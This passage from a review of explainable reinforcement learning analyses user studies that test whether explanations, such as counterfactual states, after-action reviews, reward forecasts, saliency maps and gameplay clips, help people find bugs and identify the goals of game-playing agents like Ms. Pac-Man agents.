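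RACCER discards states in which the agent does not choose the requested action a′, so all the states it returns are valid in that sense. But in a grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon, it found such a state for only 75% of requests, often because a trained agent would never choose the requested action there.

In the user study, 121 people passed the attention checks. They studied ten states from each of two dragon-shooting agents, with counterfactual states from either RACCER or *GANterfactual-RL*, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states. The RACCER group was right 76.2% of the time and the *GANterfactual-RL* group 70.9% (p = 0.0185). When the groups were asked which agent to choose for low cost and which for speed, they were right only 53.2% and 58.6% of the time (p = 0.65), where guessing would give 50%. Everyone saw counterfactual states, so the study can't show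 whether either kind was better than none.

RACCER might also have hidden the flaw in the Space Invaders agent. The agent's left and right actions move the ship, so many states reached by a sequence of actions would show it in a new place. One of the retrieved frames misled viewers by showing the blind agent's ship in a different position. A counterfactual state that follows the rules of the game can make it harder to see what the agent ignores.

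### What the agent expected to see

The images can also help people explain a failure they have just watched. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) used agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and added a reverse model that predicts the previous state. The world model predicts the result of the action a user would have preferred, and the reverse model works back to a state in which the agent would have taken that action.

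The agents made coffee in a small game world, following invented recipes with ingredients such as lava. They had trained in a world that never changed, and the researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object. Seventy people watched four failures and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 participants, every snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

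| What had changed | Correct with the images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object was in a new place | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and the groups took about the same time. This is one of the larger benefits reported in any study of fault finding, but the task suited the method unusually well. The reverse model had learned only from the unchanged world, so its images tended to show that world. Participants could compare them with the snapshots and look for what had changed. An ordinary screenshot from training might have helped as much, but no group received one.

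The researchers had also made the agents brittle on purpose. They knew the correct action and when each agent went wrong, and they included that moment among the four snapshots. An auditor would first have to find that moment. The participants were also looking for a change in the environment, whereas an unacceptable strategy may appear without one.

### Giving people a procedure

Roli Khanna, who had worked on the Space Invaders study, also co-wrote *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022). In the 2022 study, everyone received the same explanation, and only the instructions for using it differed. The AAR/AI procedure adapts the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed to assess people's decisions. A facilitator first explains the domain and the agent's objective. At each decision, the facilitator reviews what should happen, and the assessor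 describes what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. The assessor draws wider lessons at the end.

The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and chose its moves by predicting what would follow. The explanation showed part of this search, including predicted positions and chances of winning. It contained ten bugs, such as a damaged base that regained its health, which the rules do not allow. The bugs had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them after people in pilot studies struggled to notice them.

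The 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken an AI course. All predicted the agent's next move, watched it, and marked problems in the explanation. The review group also had to say what was wrong, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

| | Review procedure (33 people) | No procedure (32 people) |
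|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that earned credit) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The improvement in recall was highly significant (p < 0.0001), while the improvement in precision only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an average odds ratio. Average recall was about three times as high.

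Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. They also each made about 11 reports that earned no credit, compared with five or six in the other group. Some of these reports repeated earlier ones, and others may have identified real problems outside the list of ten, but an auditor's client would still have to investigate them.

The review group spent significantly more time on both decisions, so the extra time may account for part of the benefit. Differences in reported workload were not significant. All participants knew that the agent would lose and that they were supposed to find problems, so this study could not measure how often people would reject a sound agent either. The bugs were errors in the agent's predictions, which anyone who knew the rules could recognise, but a strategy can be unacceptable even when every prediction is correct.

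Other researchers have since adapted the procedure. *How Far Are We?* (2023) used it to help participants assess the faults of a generative AI tool for software engineering. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that replays a mission with the human's and the agent's views side by side and lets the human ask a language model questions about the record.

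An advantage for auditors is that they could use the procedure with any explanation, or with footage alone. Khanna and colleagues did not test it with footage alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on inspecting the agent's predictions. Testing a group that followed the same steps with only a recording would show whether the explanation was necessary.

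## Identifying which goal a Ms. Pac-Man agent was trained on

Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each on a different reward, and one learned to die as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' moves and asked them to pick the matching goal from a list.

### Four rewards for one game

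| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

Energy pills temporarily turn the ghosts blue, which lets Ms. Pac-Man eat them. Towers and colleagues wanted goals that led to visibly different play and ranged from intuitive to counterintuitive.

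The study used 20 game situations, five from each goal, and explained what each of the four agents would do in every one, so the board position did not indicate which agent a question was about. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, for a total of 1,600 answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The answer key records the reward an agent was trained on, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents did. The Ms. Pac-Man agents also made some moves that looked poor for their own goals.

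Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, had run a smaller test of this kind. They trained one agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost in a miniature Pac-Man game, then asked participants to label each agent's goal "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Their method groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then marks "strategic states" that lie on many of its routes out of each group. In a grid of four connected rooms, for example, these are the doorways. Across 32 usable responses, people identified the goal more accurately from strategic states than from a display of rules extracted with VIPER (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule displays. But both goals were sensible, so the test could not show whether people recognise a goal they would object to.

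### Clips, forecasts, actions and maps

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis, reports the same study in more detail. One kind of explanation was a clip of the agent's earlier play. A program compresses the network's activations for each stored frame into 16 numbers, E(oᵢ), and finds the frame closest to the current one, o:

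i* = argminᵢ ‖E(oᵢ) − E(o)‖

It then plays the recording from that frame. The viewer sees what the agent did after a similar moment, which may differ from what it is about to do.

Another explanation was a forecast of future rewards. The Towers network splits an action value by time, rather than by component as reward bars do, and gives a separate figure for each of the next 40 steps. Participants saw these figures in a chart with a summary written by a language model. To get such forecasts for an existing agent, an auditor would have to retrain it with extra outputs, and the retrained network only approximates the original's action values.

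The other two explanations covered only the next action. One was a short description of it, such as "move right", and the other was a saliency map made with SARFA. They served as baselines for the clips and forecasts, which Towers had helped develop.

### Which goals people recognised

The goal columns in this table give the number of correct answers out of about 100:

| Explanation | Average accuracy | Dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
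|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar past play | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Forecast of coming rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

Only participants who watched the clips did clearly better than guessing for every goal. But for the dot-eating agent, they chose "pills and ghosts" slightly more often than the right answer (46 times against 41), perhaps because the pills lie on the same paths as the dots. They mistook the life-losing agent for a pill-and-ghost eater 28 times and for a survivor 21 times. An agent that benefits from being caught heads for the ghosts, much as a ghost-hunting agent does. When the ghosts are blue and can't kill it, it does best to avoid them, which could look like caution. One participant asked, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make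 a mistake?", and a single clip of a death may not be enough to tell.

The forecast worked mainly for the life-losing agent, the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, participants were right in 89 of 299 cases (29.8%). Someone who knew the reward rules could probably have used the forecasts to tell these goals apart too, because the agents could expect rewards at very different rates. Over 40 steps, the dot-eating agent could expect 13 to 20 rewards (one every two or three steps), the pill-and-ghost agent one or two (one every 20 to 30 steps), and the survival agent 40 (one at every step). Yet participants mistook the survival agent for a dot eater 42 times and recognised it only 27 times.

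An auditor could not rely on negative predicted rewards to reveal an unacceptable goal. If Towers and colleagues had given the life-losing agent a reward of +1 for each death, it could have learned much the same strategy with no negative rewards in its forecast. The delivery robot that crosses flower beds would likewise forecast positive rewards for its deliveries.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal:

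- For the dot-eating agent, it was pills and ghosts (30 answers, against 27 correct).
- For the pill-and-ghost agent, it was survival (33 against 21).
- For the survival agent, it was pills and ghosts (33 against 27).
- For the life-losing agent, it was dots (37 against 16).

It is more likely that most viewers learned very little from the maps than that they consistently misread them. That would fit the Amidar experiments, in which maps correctly highlighted the score but did not show how the agent used it. Towers and colleagues instead suggest that viewers consistently misread the maps because the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those the network relies on, but the evidence for consistent misreading is weak. If everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. A chi-squared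 test of whether people's answers varied with the agent's goal, using the published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.2.

### Expecting a sensible goal

When people had only the next action to judge from, they chose survival as the goal 144 times, eating dots 111 times and losing a life 86 times. They saw each agent about equally often, so an even spread would be 100 each. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agents were trying to survive or eat dots. This preference also explains much of people's apparent success at identifying the survival agent. They chose survival in 46 of the 100 cases where it was the right answer, but also in 98 of the 300 where it was wrong.

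The pattern does not fit the suggestion perfectly, because the least popular answer, with 59 choices, was pills and ghosts, which is a sensible goal. Towers considers another possible cause in the thesis, which is that some of the agents had the same best action in nine of the 20 situations. Five of these overlaps involved the dot-eating and survival agents. A description such as "move left" can't distinguish two agents that would both move left. Towers doubts that the overlap accounts for the whole imbalance. With each of the other explanations, participants also chose losing a life 75 times out of 400, less often than if their choices had been evenly spread. Asking people to pick a goal before they saw any explanation would have measured the preference directly.

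This expectation matters most when an explanation is ambiguous. Suppose an auditor starts out 95% sure that an agent is trying to survive and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is trying to die. If the explanation fits both goals equally well, the auditor will still be 95% sure afterwards. Relying on the expectation will usually give the right answer, because most agents have been given sensible rewards. But when it gives the wrong answer, the auditor will approve an agent with an unacceptable goal, which is what the audit is supposed to prevent. Solomon and colleagues describe a similar default among people who corrected an agent, who tended to assume that their feedback had improved it.

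To see how well each explanation would expose the unacceptable goal, "lose a life" can be treated as a rejection of the agent:

| Explanation | Hits: life-losing agent rejected | False alarms: other agents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of coming rewards | 51 of 101 (50%) | 24 of 299 (8%) |
| Clips of similar past play | 45 of 101 (45%) | 30 of 299 (10%) |
| Description of the next action | 26 of 100 (26%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
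| Saliency map | 16 of 100 (16%) | 59 of 300 (20%) |

On this measure the forecast did about as well as the clips, despite its much lower overall accuracy. Even with those two explanations, people failed to identify the life-losing agent about half the time or more, although its goal was on their list of options.

### Confidence and understanding

Participants rated their confidence after each answer. They were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and only 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Across participants, average confidence had a correlation of 0.159 with accuracy, so it accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation. The relationship also depended on the explanation:

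| Explanation | Accuracy when unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar past play | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| Forecast of coming rewards | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 18% | 25% | 24% |

Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only for the clips. Towers and colleagues report that with the next-action description, accuracy fell with each step up in confidence. But their figures show that accuracy was between 28.6% and 29.7% at the three middle levels, and the inverse relationship comes from nine "very unconfident" answers (55.6% right) and 48 "very confident" ones (20.8% right). It would be safer to conclude that confidence was unrelated to accuracy here. That is still a problem for an auditor, since people felt confident about more than half of these answers.

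Participants' ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the clips 3.56 and the next-action description 3.50, although accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. For the description, they may have been rating how easily they understood the words "move left" rather than how well they understood the agent. The forecast received the lowest rating, 3.01, but came second in accuracy. People who said they had understood little or nothing of the forecasts averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for those who said they had mostly or completely understood them. These groups had only 32 and 40 people, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people know when they have understood.

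The same problem appears outside reinforcement learning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants received explanations of varying correctness and had to predict an AI system's output. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still did when the explanations were 55% correct. Ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with the accuracy of people's predictions (0.24 at most). A questionnaire with several such items may therefore look reliable because its answers agree, yet measure something other than understanding.

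### Clips without a footage group

Four questions per explanation are too few to judge any one participant. If 100 people guessed at random, about five would get three or four right. With saliency maps, five people did that well, compared with eight for the next-action description, nine for the forecast and 44 for the clips. The averages are more reliable because each is based on 400 answers.

Towers and colleagues tested comprehension at the start and before each explanation, but included no attention checks during the survey. Most people spent between three and six minutes on all 16 questions, and some may have clicked through without reading. Careless answers would lower accuracy and make the differences between explanations look smaller than they were. They would not explain why the clips did best, since everyone saw all four explanations in random order.

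The agents may also have been trained too briefly. Towers and colleagues trained them for 10 million steps and suggest that 200 million, with a stronger algorithm, might produce fewer odd moves. When an agent trained to survive blunders into a ghost, it is hard to distinguish from an agent that was seeking the ghost. Cleaner play would make the test easier but not necessarily more realistic, because auditors will also encounter imperfect agents.

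No participant took part as a professional auditor. The 39 who had studied or implemented AI averaged 33.0%, and the 61 who had not averaged 36.2%, so general AI experience gave no advantage. This result is weak evidence of how someone trained to read reward forecasts would perform. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation designed for debugging may help a researcher without helping an end user judge how far to trust the agent. Several participants said they could not follow the charts.

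The most serious gap in the goal study is that no group saw only footage, so the study cannot show that explanations work better than watching the agent play. Gyevnar and Towers had recommended a condition without explanations, *GANterfactual-RL* included one, and Septon and colleagues at least compared reward bars with clips of play. The most successful explanation in the goal study was itself a video of the agent's behaviour. Its lead over the other three could mean that finding a similar past situation is valuable, or that people recognise goals better by watching an agent move than by reading about its next action.

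A fair comparison would show another group clips of the same length from random points in the same agent's play. A third group could watch whole games, as an auditor can. Towers and colleagues chose the goals to produce visibly different behaviour, so people might identify them very well from ordinary footage. An agent trained to survive may die early in one game through bad luck or a poor move, but an agent trained to lose lives should die early in game after game.
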